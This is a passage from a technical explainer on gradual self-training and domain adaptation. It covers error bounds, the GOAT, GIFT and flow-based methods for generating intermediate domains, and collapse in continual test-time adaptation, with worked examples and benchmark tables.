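If the source loss, α* and the sampling error are all zero, the bound is zero for any number of steps. This applies to the rotating clusters if they are very tight. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 30 degrees moves each cluster by 0.52, about half the available margin of 1. A step of 60 degrees would move each cluster by exactly 1, which is too far for the theorem to apply, although gradual self-training would still succeed.

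If the initial loss is above zero, the bound soon becomes uninformative. Smaller shifts bring the factor closer to 2 but never below it, so however small the shifts are, a source loss of 1% gives a simplified bound above 100% after six steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a method for keeping malware detectors up to date, describes repeated use of the one-step theorem as an exponential improvement over direct adaptation, but repeating the theorem makes the upper bound on the loss grow exponentially.

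### How errors can double

Kumar and colleagues argue that exponential growth in error can really happen and is not just a weakness of their proof. In their example, the data points lie on a line and the margin is 1. Half of the points are negative and sit at −10. Nearly all the positive points sit at 1, but a small group, 1% of all points, lies to the left of the source classifier's boundary at 0 and is mislabeled. A second positive group, 0.5% of all points, then moves left in two steps. After the first step it is still just to the right of the boundary, and after the second it has crossed the boundary and is mislabeled too. More groups follow in the same way, starting with 1% of all points and doubling in size each time. The error rises from 1% to 1.5%, 2.5%, 4.5%, 8.5%, 16.5% and 32.5% over 12 steps, and eventually the classifier mislabels every positive point.

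A boundary at −5 would have been right in every domain, but the students never move there. When a group comes close to the boundary, a student could give that group more margin by moving the boundary left, but this would contradict the wrong pseudo-labels already there. As long as the approaching group is somewhat smaller than the group with wrong labels, keeping the old boundary gives a lower loss.

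Kumar and colleagues' example needs a small correction. They place the moving group first at 0.5 and then at −0.1, alongside the original errors. With those positions, the old boundary has a loss of 1.15% on the first set of pseudo-labels and a boundary at −5 has a loss of 1%, so the first student would move its boundary and correct every error. Positions of 0.01 and −0.98 produce the growth described here, and each move is still shorter than the margin.

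Without a shift, errors accumulate at most linearly. Kumar and colleagues prove that if all the domains have the same distribution, the loss after T rounds is at most T + 1 times the initial loss. For an initial loss of 1%, this allows at most 11% after ten rounds. The bound holds because each round can add no more than the loss measured against the pseudo-labels, which comes only from examples near the boundary, and self-training never increases that loss. A shift removes this protection by bringing new examples to the boundary.

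Even a single round of self-training without a shift can almost double the loss. Suppose 1% of the examples are positive, sit at 0 and have the wrong pseudo-label, while slightly fewer sit at 1 and have the correct one. The two groups are only 1 apart, so no boundary can fit both with a margin of 1. The student minimizes its loss by fitting the larger, mislabeled group instead of the smaller, correctly labeled one.

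### Why normal clusters allow a better result

Kumar and colleagues also study a simpler data distribution, for which errors need not accumulate. The two classes are normally distributed around opposite centers, with the same variance in every direction. The starting weights must lie within a distance of 1/4 of the best weights, which have length 1, so their direction can be off by up to about 14 degrees. Each center must stay at least some distance D from the midpoint between the classes and can move by at most D/4 per step. Under these conditions, and with unlimited unlabeled data, every later student is the best possible classifier for its domain, however many steps there are.

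Unlike in the worst case, each round removes the previous error instead of adding to it. Among weights near the old ones, the loss on unlabeled data has a single minimum, which is the best classifier. The search has to stay near the old weights because the best classifier's mirror image has the same loss, and a student could reach it after too large a jump. The limit on movement allows a rotation of about 14 degrees per step, so this theorem would cover swapping the two clusters only if the swap took at least 13 steps.

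The theorem assumes that each round finds this nearby minimum. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier work shows only that self-training lowers the loss. Frei and colleagues' guarantee for round clusters fills part of this gap, because it covers a concrete training procedure. The starting classifier could come from the previous domain if its error on the new domain is below the very small constant their guarantee requires.

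### Regularization, hard labels and a bounded loss

Gradual self-training needs a limit on the weights even with infinite data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the limit mainly prevents overfitting and so matters less as the dataset grows. Without the limit, the student can fit the pseudo-labels perfectly while keeping the teacher's boundary. Suppose the teacher's smallest score on the new domain is 0.01 in absolute value. Multiplying all its weights by 100 raises every score to at least 1 in absolute value, so the loss on the pseudo-labels is zero, but the predictions don't change. This rescaled teacher is therefore an optimal student. In the rotating example, the student would keep the horizontal boundary at every step and end up wrong on everything. With the limit, the student has to place its boundary far from the data, and this distance protects the pseudo-labels during the next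 shift.

Training on soft labels can also produce a student that makes the same predictions as the teacher. If the teacher gives an example an 80% probability of being positive, the usual log loss is lowest when the student also predicts 80%, so copying the teacher is optimal on any dataset. Training on hard labels instead pushes the student to be more confident than the teacher.

This argument applies to soft labels without regularization. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyzes linear classifiers on two normally distributed clusters whose centers do not move. If only a few rounds are available, fairly hard labels and large updates work best. Over many rounds, soft labels with slight regularization can gradually improve the boundary, because small updates extract information from the data with very little noise. These results come from a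 statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous. Results in practice are mixed. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) cites work that found soft labels better and other work that had to take precautions against trivial solutions. Gradual self-training normally spends one round on each domain, which is closer to Takahashi's few-round setting, where fairly hard labels work best.

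The theorem also requires the loss to have an upper limit. The more common hinge loss, max{1 − m, 0}, grows without limit as a prediction becomes more wrong, so a few distant examples can outweigh all the others. In a counterexample by Kumar and colleagues, the second coordinate predicts the label perfectly in every domain, but the source classifier uses the first. For 99% of the examples, the first coordinate starts equal to the label, shrinks to a third of that and then reverses sign. The other 1% have the wrong sign in the first coordinate from the start and values of ±99 in the second.

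The source classifier gives this 1% the wrong pseudo-labels. On the intermediate domain, each of these examples pushes the student away from the second coordinate 99 times as strongly as each of the others pushes toward it, so the two effects cancel exactly. The student continues to use the first coordinate, and after the next shift it is wrong on every example. With the ramp loss, each outlier contributes at most 1 to the loss, so the student switches to the second coordinate and stays correct. Kumar and colleagues say the hinge loss usually works better in practice because it is easier to minimize. They trained their neural networks with cross-entropy, which is also unbounded, so the experiments do not test this part of the theory.

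### Rotated digits and yearbook portraits

Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with direct adaptation on three datasets:

- The artificial data consist of two normally distributed classes in 100 dimensions, whose centers and variances change over ten intermediate domains.
- Rotating MNIST uses handwritten digits. The source images are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the 42,000 intermediate images by 5 to 60 degrees, and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees. Each digit appears at only one angle, so a model cannot follow an individual image as it turns.
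- Portraits consists of yearbook photographs of American high school seniors, and the task is to predict gender. The source photographs date from 1905 to 1935, the 14,000 intermediate ones from 1935 to 1969, and the target ones from 1969 to 1973.

The image models were small convolutional networks. Gradual self-training split the intermediate images into consecutive groups of 2,000, which gave 21 rounds on the digits and seven on Portraits. Direct adaptation ran for the same number of rounds, always on target data. Another comparison pooled all the unlabeled data and ignored their order. In each round, every method discarded the 10% of examples with the least confident predictions. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

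| Method | Artificial data | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Direct adaptation | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Pooled unlabeled data | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The clearest result is for rotating MNIST, where direct adaptation gained about one point over the source model and gradual self-training gained 56. Both methods used the same number of unlabeled images, so extra data cannot explain the difference. Pooling the images from all the intermediate angles reached only 38.0%, so most of the benefit came from using them in order. The source model often mislabels strongly rotated digits, and pooling includes those wrong labels in the first round of training. Gradual self-training labels those digits only after the model has adapted to slightly smaller angles.

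The gain on Portraits is smaller and less certain. Direct adaptation had only the 2,000 target photographs to train on. When Kumar and colleagues trained every method for 50% more epochs, direct adaptation rose to 80.7% and gradual self-training stayed at 83.9%, which cut the lead from 6.9 points to 3.2. However, gradual self-training still led even though the proportion of women in Portraits changes over the years, which violates a condition of the theorem.

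The advantage did not depend on the confidence filter or on the size of the groups. Without the filter, gradual self-training reached 80.3% on the digits and 81.7% on Portraits, compared with 31.1% and 76.9% for direct adaptation. With groups of 1,000 images instead of 2,000, it reached 90.4% and 83.8%, compared with 36.0% and 77.9%.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a longer, much harder sequence, extending the intermediate Portraits data from 14,000 to 20,000 photographs and testing on the next 2,000. Gradual self-training was still the most accurate, but reached only 60.6%, compared with 57.4% for pooling and 56.5% for direct adaptation. Without knowing the source model's accuracy on these later photographs, we cannot tell whether any of the methods corrected errors or amplified them.

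Another set of runs tested regularization and hard labels. Regularization for the networks meant dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and batch normalization, which rescales its internal values. Both versions in the regularization comparison started from the same unregularized source model, which may explain why the results in the top row are slightly below the main image results.

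| Gradual self-training | Artificial data | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization and hard labels | 99.3 | 83.8 | 82.6 |
| Hard labels, no regularization | 84.6 | 45.8 | 76.5 |
| Regularization, soft labels | 90.5 | 44.1 | 80.1 |

Removing either ingredient lowered accuracy by 38 to 40 points on the digits and by much less on Portraits. The weakened versions still did better than the source model, although in theory they might make no progress. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary neural network training itself has a regularizing effect. The dropout and batch normalization used in the experiment are quite different from the theorem's limit on the length of the weights, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the specific theorem.

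One experiment tested whether more data could replace regularization by rotating the same set of digits 3 degrees at a time, for 20 steps. With 2,000 images, accuracy was 93.1% with regularization and 55.7% without it. With 20,000 images, it was 87.4% with regularization and 55.1% without it. Ten times as much data did not improve the unregularized model, which fits the claim that regularization does something here other than prevent overfitting.

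Some newer methods that use the intermediate domains are more accurate than gradual self-training on these two image datasets. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.0% on rotating MNIST and 87.6% on Portraits. Its method learns how features move from one domain to the next and relies on the source labels instead of pseudo-labels. The paper lists gradual self-training at 83.8% and 82.6%. Those figures match the regularization test of Kumar and colleagues, not their higher main results, so the new method's lead is somewhat overstated. The paper also reports that DANN and two other methods that match source and target directly reached only 44% to 52% on rotating MNIST, so a large shift in one step is evidently difficult for other approaches too.

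### Which kind of gradual change helps

Gradual change between domains does not always help self-training. In a control experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the source and target of rotating MNIST but replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of slightly and strongly rotated digits. In the first of 20 domains, 5% of the digits were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees and the rest by 0 to 5 degrees. The share of strongly rotated digits then grew by 5 percentage points per domain until it reached 100%. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, about the same as the 33.0% from direct adaptation.

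These steps are small by one common measure, because only 5% of the images change from one domain to the next, but they are large in Wasserstein-infinity distance, because each changed image is replaced by one rotated about 55 degrees further. The source model therefore has to label strongly rotated digits from the first round, without first learning from slightly rotated ones. Mixing would be even less useful with the two rotating clusters. Their source and target look identical without labels, so every mixture of them would look the same too, and the intermediate data would not show the swap.

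The examples must therefore shift gradually, with each domain close enough to the last for the current model to label most of the new examples correctly. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) describes gradual self-training as unsuitable when only a few, widely spaced domains are available, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) fills such gaps with artificial domains.

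## Choosing the number and path of intermediate domains

Gradual self-training requires choosing how many intermediate domains to use and where they should lie between source and target. The exponential bound of Kumar and colleagues is of little help for long sequences. Wang and colleagues concluded from their linear bound that a moderate number of steps is best and that the domains should follow the shortest route from source to target. The conclusion about the shortest route inspired a method for generating intermediate domains where no real ones exist.

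### A bound that adds errors

For T steps, n unlabeled examples per domain and a neural network with L layers, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target loss ≤ source loss + O( TΔ + T/√n + T√(log(1/δ)/n) + 1/√(nT) + √((log nT)^(3L−2)/(nT)) + √(log(1/δ)/(nT)) )

The O notation omits constants. Δ is the average distance between consecutive domains, so TΔ is the length of the path. The next two terms are estimation errors, which accumulate because every student learns from a finite sample. The last three terms shrink as the total number of unlabeled examples, nT, grows.

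The distance is W_p, where p is at least 1. With p = 1, it is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. A larger p gives more weight to long moves, and the W∞ used by Kumar and colleagues depends only on the longest. Wang and colleagues measure changes in the label as well as in the input.

The exponential growth disappears because of two assumptions. The first limits how fast things can change: the classifier's score changes by at most R per unit of distance, and the loss by at most s per unit of change in the score or label. For any such classifier and any domains P and Q,

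| loss on P − loss on Q | ≤ s√(R² + 1) · W_p(P, Q)

A shift therefore increases the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on its current size, whereas in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues it multiplies the loss. The second assumption, hidden in the proof, is that the student's output equals the teacher's on every unlabeled example. The student then has the same loss as its teacher, apart from sampling error.

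### Why errors can still double

In Kumar and colleagues' example of exponential growth, the error rises from 1% to 32.5% in 12 steps as larger and larger groups of positive examples cross the boundary. All 12 steps have the same size in W∞, because some examples always move by 0.99. The average distance moved, however, grows from 0.005 in the first step, when 0.5% of the examples move, to 0.158 in the last, when 16% do. These averages add up to a path length of 0.62, and with R and s equal to 1, the inequality allows the loss to rise by up to 0.88. The example is therefore compatible with a bound linear in path length, because the average distance per step grows exponentially.

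The assumption about the student is harder to defend. The previous section described a round without any shift in which a student with hard labels and limited weights almost doubled its loss, even with unlimited data. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the loss cannot increase under the same conditions. The proof covers students that copy their teacher's output, which regularization and hard labels are meant to prevent.

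The bound also can't explain why gradual self-training helps. Applied directly to the source classifier, the inequality gives

target loss of the source classifier ≤ source loss + s√(R² + 1) · W_p(source, target)

The direct distance is never longer than a path through intermediate domains, so this guarantee for not adapting the model is at least as good as the one for gradual self-training. The linear bound limits how much damage a long sequence can do if students stay close to their teachers. The margin argument of Kumar and colleagues better explains why small steps help.

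### How many steps to take

Suppose each domain has 10,000 unlabeled examples and the path is as short as possible, adding 5 percentage points to the loss. For simplicity, let the accumulated estimation error be T/√n and combine the last three terms of the bound into 16/√(nT), where 16 is illustrative. The table shows the resulting additions to the source loss, in percentage points.

| Steps T | Each shift | All shifts together | Estimation error | Sample-size term | Total |
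|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 22 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 11.3 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 | 19.3 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 25 |

Four steps give the lowest total. More steps make each shift smaller, but the shifts still add up to 5 points, so the early improvement comes entirely from the additional data. The best number of steps depends on the constants hidden by the O notation. If the 16 were 1, a single step would be best. If every hidden constant is instead set to 1 and the printed logarithmic factor is used for a three-layer network, that term alone exceeds 2,000% at one step. The bound is therefore useful for understanding the shape of the trade-off, but not for calculating T.

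In the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, smaller shifts reduce how much the loss can grow at each step, but using more steps can still increase the total growth. Suppose the whole shift is twice the margin and is divided equally between steps. With two steps, each shift is too large for the theorem to apply. With no sampling error and a perfect classifier available in every domain, the loss can grow by a factor of up to 216 over three steps, 256 over four and 729 over six. The best choice is then the smallest number of steps that keeps each shift comfortably inside the margin.

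To test their prediction, Wang and colleagues varied T on rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, yearbook portraits and tabular forest data, using three values of n and 20 runs for each setting. The target error fell and then rose as T increased. But each extra step also added n examples, so the experiment does not separate the effect of smaller shifts from that of more data.

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the student replaced the teacher. Accuracy again rose with more frequent replacement up to a point, and with ordinary repeated self-training it then dropped quickly. They suggest that it dropped because errors accumulated or because each student had too little time to adapt.

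### The shortest path

The path term TΔ is at least the direct distance from source to target. It equals that distance only if the domains lie in order along a shortest path, or geodesic. One way to construct a geodesic is to pair the source and target examples to minimize the total transport cost, then move each source example in a straight line toward its partner. A quarter of the way along the path, each example has covered a quarter of its own distance.

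A shorter path is not always better for self-training. Suppose two clusters on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1 swap places, each keeping its label. The straight path has length 2, but it takes both clusters through the center, where they coincide and no classifier can separate them. Self-training works on the longer path around the circle, which has a total length of 3.1 when divided into six steps.

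With p = 1, the shortest path is not unique. A path that replaces 5% of the source examples with target examples at each of 20 steps is also exactly as long as the direct distance. Kumar and colleagues built mixtures this way, and gradual self-training on them reached only 33.5% accuracy, yet the bound is as good for this path as for one that moves every image gradually. With p = 2, the mixture path can be up to 4.5 times as long as the direct distance, so the choice of p matters more than the theorem suggests.

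Wang and colleagues varied the number of domains along one chosen path per dataset, such as a steady rotation. They did not compare different paths, so they did not test the prediction about paths.

### Generating domains by optimal transport

Gradual self-training normally assumes that intermediate domains are observed, as *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) points out. When they are missing or far apart, an engineer can try to construct them. *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, the 2023 paper by He, Wang, Li and Zhao that extends the linear bound, proposes a method called GOAT:

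1. Pass the source and target examples through an encoder, which in the experiments consists of the first two layers of the image network.
2. Find the cheapest pairing of source and target features. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution is a table of weights γ_ij that say how much of source example i goes to target example j.
3. For every pair with a positive weight, create the feature vector ((T − t)/T) · z_i + (t/T) · z_j for each step t.
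4. Run gradual self-training on these generated domains in order.

If some real intermediate domains exist, GOAT fills the gaps between them. An exact solution is slow for large datasets because its running time grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of examples. An approximation reduces this to roughly the square.

The table shows target accuracy (%) for gradual self-training with only the real domains (left of each arrow) and with four generated domains added in each gap between them (right). Here the rotated digits turn by 45 degrees in total, and the brightened digits have 1 added to every pixel value.

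| Real intermediate domains | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 → 47.5 | 40.5 → 79.1 | 73.3 → 74.2 | 63.0 → 66.5 |
| 2 | 61.6 → 70.3 | 67.6 → 90.3 | 77.0 → 77.2 | 66.9 → 69.8 |
| 4 | 75.5 → 82.7 | 77.4 → 91.3 | 82.0 → 81.8 | 67.7 → 69.4 |

GOAT worked best on the brightened digits, where the real shift is a straight line in pixel space and the pairing that minimizes squared distance joins each image to its own brighter copy. For rotation, the midpoint of a straight line between an upright digit and a turned one is a blend of the two images instead of a digit at half the angle. Without any real intermediate domain, generated domains lowered accuracy on the rotated digits whether GOAT created one, two, three or four. CoVi, a competing method that also trains on mixtures of images, lowered it too, from 50.3% to 48.4%. With two real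 intermediate domains, the gaps between domains are smaller, so a straight line follows the rotation more closely, and GOAT raised accuracy by almost nine points.

On Portraits, the differences in the table are smaller than the uncertainty over five runs. GOAT looks better in the paper's own comparisons because they use the best number of generated domains in each case, which gives 79.9% on Portraits with two real domains. An engineer could not identify the best number of generated domains without target labels.

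A further experiment on the rotated digits, with two real domains, tested whether the pairing matters. Random and uniform pairings generated the same amount of data but gave little or no gain over ordinary gradual self-training. Optimal transport came close to an ideal pairing that joins each digit to its own rotated copy. This is good evidence that the pairing matters, but the test was favorable because every target image had an exact counterpart in the source, which is rare in real datasets.

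### Interpolating toward pseudo-labeled examples

GIFT, the method of Abnar and colleagues, also creates features between source and target examples, but it uses pseudo-labels to choose the pairs. The teacher labels a batch of target images, and GIFT pairs each source image with a target image that has the same label. It can also take the distance between features into account, with similar results. It then computes

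z = (1 − λ) · (source features) + λ · (target features)

The teacher labels these mixed features, and the student trains on the ones labeled most confidently. The student later replaces the teacher. λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Random pairing that ignored the labels gave worse results.

Abnar and colleagues altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, and compared GIFT with repeated self-training on the target images. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

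| Shift | Before adaptation | Repeated self-training | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 55–60 degrees | 38.0 | 39.6 | 43.6 |
| Rescaled | 55.9 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| Moved sideways by 0–100% of the maximum | 55.1 | 80.8 | 85.9 |
| Moved sideways by 50–100% of the maximum | 26.2 | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Blurred | 35.1 | 31.1 | 54.5 |

GIFT helped most on the blurred images, where repeated self-training amplified errors. All of those images were equally blurred, so self-training had no easier target examples to start with. The comparison is less controlled because GIFT updated its teacher 20 times and repeated self-training only five, although GIFT was also less sensitive to the number of updates. Rotation was difficult for GIFT, as it was for GOAT. On four natural shifts, GIFT had no clear advantage, with results ranging from 1.0 point below repeated self-training to 1.4 points above it.

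### Following a gradient flow

GOAT and GIFT choose partners and then draw straight lines. A gradient flow instead moves the whole distribution a little at a time in the direction that makes it more like the target. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) treats the intermediate domains as snapshots of such a flow. Each new domain solves a problem of the form

next domain = the distribution q that minimizes D(q, target) + (1/(2η)) · W₂(q, current domain)²

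where D measures the difference from the target and η is the step size. The second term penalizes large moves. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 4 apart, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D and η = 1, each step halves the remaining distance. The domains then lie 2, 1 and 0.5 from the target after one, two and three steps. The first step is the largest, so a classifier with a small margin could fail before the later, gentler steps begin. A smaller η avoids this but requires more steps.

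A flow that depends only on unlabeled data cannot keep the classes apart. If the two rotating clusters have swapped places, source and target look identical without labels, so D is already zero and the flow never moves. Every generated domain is then a copy of the source, and self-training ends with every target label wrong.

Of the recent methods discussed here, FlowGDA has the highest reported accuracy on rotating digits and Portraits. Huang and colleagues designed it to move features continuously because they expect errors to accumulate over a discrete sequence of domains. But FlowGDA learns this motion from real intermediate domains, so its results are not evidence that a generated path can replace them.

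### When a generated path joins the wrong classes

When the intermediate domain is missing from the three-domain example of Kumar and colleagues, much depends on how source and target examples are paired. Optimal transport pairs the positive source example at (1, 1) with the positive target example at (1, −1/3), which is 1.33 away, rather than the negative one at (−1, 1/3), which is 2.11 away. It also pairs the two negative examples. The midpoints of the two pairs are exactly the missing domain, so gradual self-training succeeds as before.

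Halving the first coordinate of every point leaves each source example 1.33 from the target example of its own class, but only 1.20 from the target example of the other class. Optimal transport then pairs examples of different classes, and the midpoints become (0, 2/3) and (0, −2/3). The source classifier labels these midpoints by their second coordinate. Because their first coordinate is always 0, the student learns to use only the second, and it mislabels both target examples. Real intermediate examples at (0.5, 1/3) and (−0.5, −1/3) would still have led to the correct labels.

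Pairing by pseudo-label can fail even when pairing by distance gives the right answer. In the original version of the example, the source classifier mislabels both target points, so GIFT pairs each with a source example of the wrong class. A student trained along the resulting path gradually learns the teacher's mistakes. Abnar and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee for GIFT.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* assumes that the relation between features and labels is the same in every domain, but this assumption does not prevent the failure. In both versions of the example, the sign of the first coordinate gives the correct label everywhere, yet in one of them transport pairs points from different classes. GOAT needs the stronger condition that the optimal pairing matches points of the same class and that the straight lines between paired points avoid regions where the current classifier is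 wrong.

### Information or assumption

A generated path adds no information about the target labels. GOAT and GIFT compute the path from the labeled source data, the unlabeled target data and the current model, all of which the engineer already has. If two labelings of the target fit those data equally well, the generated domains can't show which is right. They favor one labeling because the method assumes that classes move in a particular way, just as a consistency penalty assumes that similar examples share a label.

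Such an assumption can be very useful when it is true, as the brightened digits show. Real intermediate data can test it, because they show how the examples moved. Abnar and colleagues compared real intermediate steps with those generated by GIFT on two crescent-shaped classes that rotate by 90 degrees. The source classifier labeled about 50% of the target examples correctly. Real steps improved this accuracy by about 40%, and generated steps improved it by about 20%.

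A generated path is difficult to check without target labels. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* suggests choosing the number of domains by using the most confident target pseudo-labels as a validation set. For the two clusters that swapped places, this method would favor the path that changes nothing, because the source classifier's confident pseudo-labels are all wrong.

### Real data without an order

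Sometimes an engineer has real intermediate data but doesn't know their order, as with photographs that have lost their dates. Abnar and colleagues suggest that a model can find the order by training first on the examples it is most confident about. When their target contained images moved sideways by 0 to 100%, confidence fell steadily as the movement increased, so the model trained on the easy images first. Repeated self-training reached 80.8% accuracy on that target, compared with 65.8% on a target without the small movements. The target without small movements was also harder, so part of this gap isn't due to the training order.

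Ranking examples by the model's confidence doesn't always produce a usable order. It failed on the pooled rotated digits of Kumar and colleagues, where the filter discarded only the least confident 10% in each round. A stricter filter might admit fewer strongly rotated digits at first, but it would still fail if the model were confidently wrong about them.

In 2021, Chen and Chao proposed a separate ordering step, the Intermediate Domain Labeler (IDOL). *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes it as a coarse-to-fine method for arranging data into a sequence of domains. According to Wang and colleagues, gradual self-training can perform well on the sequence that IDOL finds. The 2025 paper also mentions TTL, which selects intermediate domains by their difficulty and their closeness to one another. Any ordering based on unlabeled similarity can fail because domains that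 look alike can have different labels. The rotating clusters look the same at 0 and 180 degrees, so a method that sorts domains by their resemblance to the source would put the 180-degree domain first, even though its labels are fully swapped and the source classifier mislabels every example in it.

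## Repeated self-training on a continuing stream of data

In continual test-time adaptation, a model keeps retraining on its own predictions as new data arrives. A spam filter, for example, can go on updating this way for years. The model receives unlabeled batches one at a time and usually updates once on each. It cannot return to the source data and is not told when the distribution changes. As with a sequence of ordered domains, errors in one update affect the pseudo-labels for the next, but here there is no last round after which an engineer can stop and check the result.

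### A boundary that recovers and one that runs away

Suppose each message has a single feature x, which is normally distributed with mean −2 for legitimate messages and mean 2 for spam. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds of message are equally common. The filter marks a message as spam if x is above a boundary b. The best boundary is 0, which misclassifies 2.3% of messages.

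In each round, the filter labels a large batch with its current boundary and takes a step that lowers the loss of Chen and colleagues, exp(−|x − b|). The direction of the step depends on

push = (sum of exp(−|x − b|) over messages labeled legitimate) − (the same sum over messages labeled spam)

The boundary rises by 0.5 if the push is positive, falls by 0.5 if it is negative, and does not move if it is zero. So the boundary moves away from the side with more messages close to it. The table shows two filters whose boundaries start 0.5 apart.

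| Round | Filter 1: boundary | Marked as spam | Error | Filter 2: boundary | Marked as spam | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 42.1% | 8.0% | 2.5 | 15.4% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 47.0% | 3.7% | 3.0 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 3.5 | 3.3% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 0.07% | 49.9% |

The push on the boundary changes sign at about 1.9, just below the center of the spam. If the boundary starts lower, the many spam messages above it push it back into the gap between the classes. If it starts higher, most of the nearby messages are spam that the filter has labeled legitimate, and they push the boundary further out. The average loss falls in both runs, from 0.27 to 0.20 for the first filter and from 0.28 to 0.04 for the second, so the second filter is more confident even though it has stopped detecting spam.

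A good filter can reach the bad starting point through a run of unusual batches. If its boundary starts at 0, each batch without spam raises it by 0.5. After three such batches the boundary is at 1.5 and the filter will recover once spam returns, but after four the boundary is at 2 and the return of normal mail makes the filter worse.

### Conditions for collapse

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyzed a similar pair of classes. They call a model collapsed if some classes keep occurring in the data while the probability that the model predicts any of them goes to zero. Their classifier stores a mean and a variance for each class and assigns each example to the class under which that example is more likely. After each batch, it moves each class's mean and variance a small fraction α of the way toward those of the examples it just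 assigned to that class.

Let ε be the share of examples labeled 0 that really belong to class 1, let μ₀ and μ₁ be the true class means, and let p₀ and p₁ be the true class shares, which stay fixed. If d is the distance from the stored mean of class 0 to μ₁, then in one step

change in d ≤ α · p₀ · ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − d/(1 − ε) )

The stored mean of class 0 therefore moves toward class 1 whenever

ε > 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|

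This follows from averaging. If a fraction ε = 10% of the examples labeled 0 are typical members of class 1, the group's mean lies 10% of the way from μ₀ to μ₁, and the stored mean moves there. With true means of 0 and 2, the stored mean would stop at 0.2 if ε stayed at 10%. A collapse requires ε to keep rising ahead of the stored mean until ε reaches p₁, when the classifier labels everything 0 and its one remaining cluster covers all the data.

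The condition does not depend on the update rate α. Halving α halves the speed of the drift, which gives an engineer more time to notice it, but the drift continues in the same direction and the errors keep rising.

The theorem takes the error rate as given and doesn't explain why it rises. In their simulation, Hoang and colleagues introduced the errors themselves. They began with a perfect estimate of two classes centered at 0 and 2, fed in 6,000 examples in batches of 10, and at each step relabeled 10% of the correctly recognized class 1 examples as class 0. This persistent error in one direction caused the two clusters to collapse into one with the predicted mean and variance. Without the relabeling, the classifier remained stable, even though the classes overlap enough that the best boundary misclassifies 16% of the examples.

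The paper looked for the same pattern in neural networks by running image classifiers through a fixed series of corruptions, such as noise and blur, 20 times. A few classes dominated each batch, as they might in footage from a surveillance camera. The table gives the percentage error on the first, tenth and twentieth passes. RoTTA uses a slowly updated teacher, RDumb periodically restores the source weights, and PeTTA is the paper's own method.

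| Method | CIFAR-10-C: 1st | 10th | 20th | ImageNet-C: 1st | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

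Most of these methods would have looked safe in a single-pass test. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error stayed below the source model's for ten passes, but two passes later it was 96.5%. Similar classes also collapsed together, as the theorem's dependence on |μ₀ − μ₁| suggests. By the last pass on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labeled almost every animal "deer" and labeled vehicles "airplane".

PeTTA tracks how far each class's average features have moved from their source values. As this distance grows, the method updates the teacher more slowly and strengthens a penalty that pulls the weights back toward the source model. It also penalizes predictions that differ from the source model's. The adjustment matters, because a weight penalty of fixed strength reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 42.6% to 42.0%. The prediction penalty alone reduced it to 25.4%, and the full method reduced it to 22.8%.

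### Periodic resets on a stream of 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, argued that existing test streams were too short to reveal a slow collapse. They built a benchmark, CCC, in which each run contains 7.5 million ImageNet photographs with two corruptions at a time, one fading out as the other grows stronger. Its three difficulty levels keep an unadapted network's accuracy near 34%, 17% and 2%, so that a fall in accuracy reflects the adaptation and not harder images. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions.

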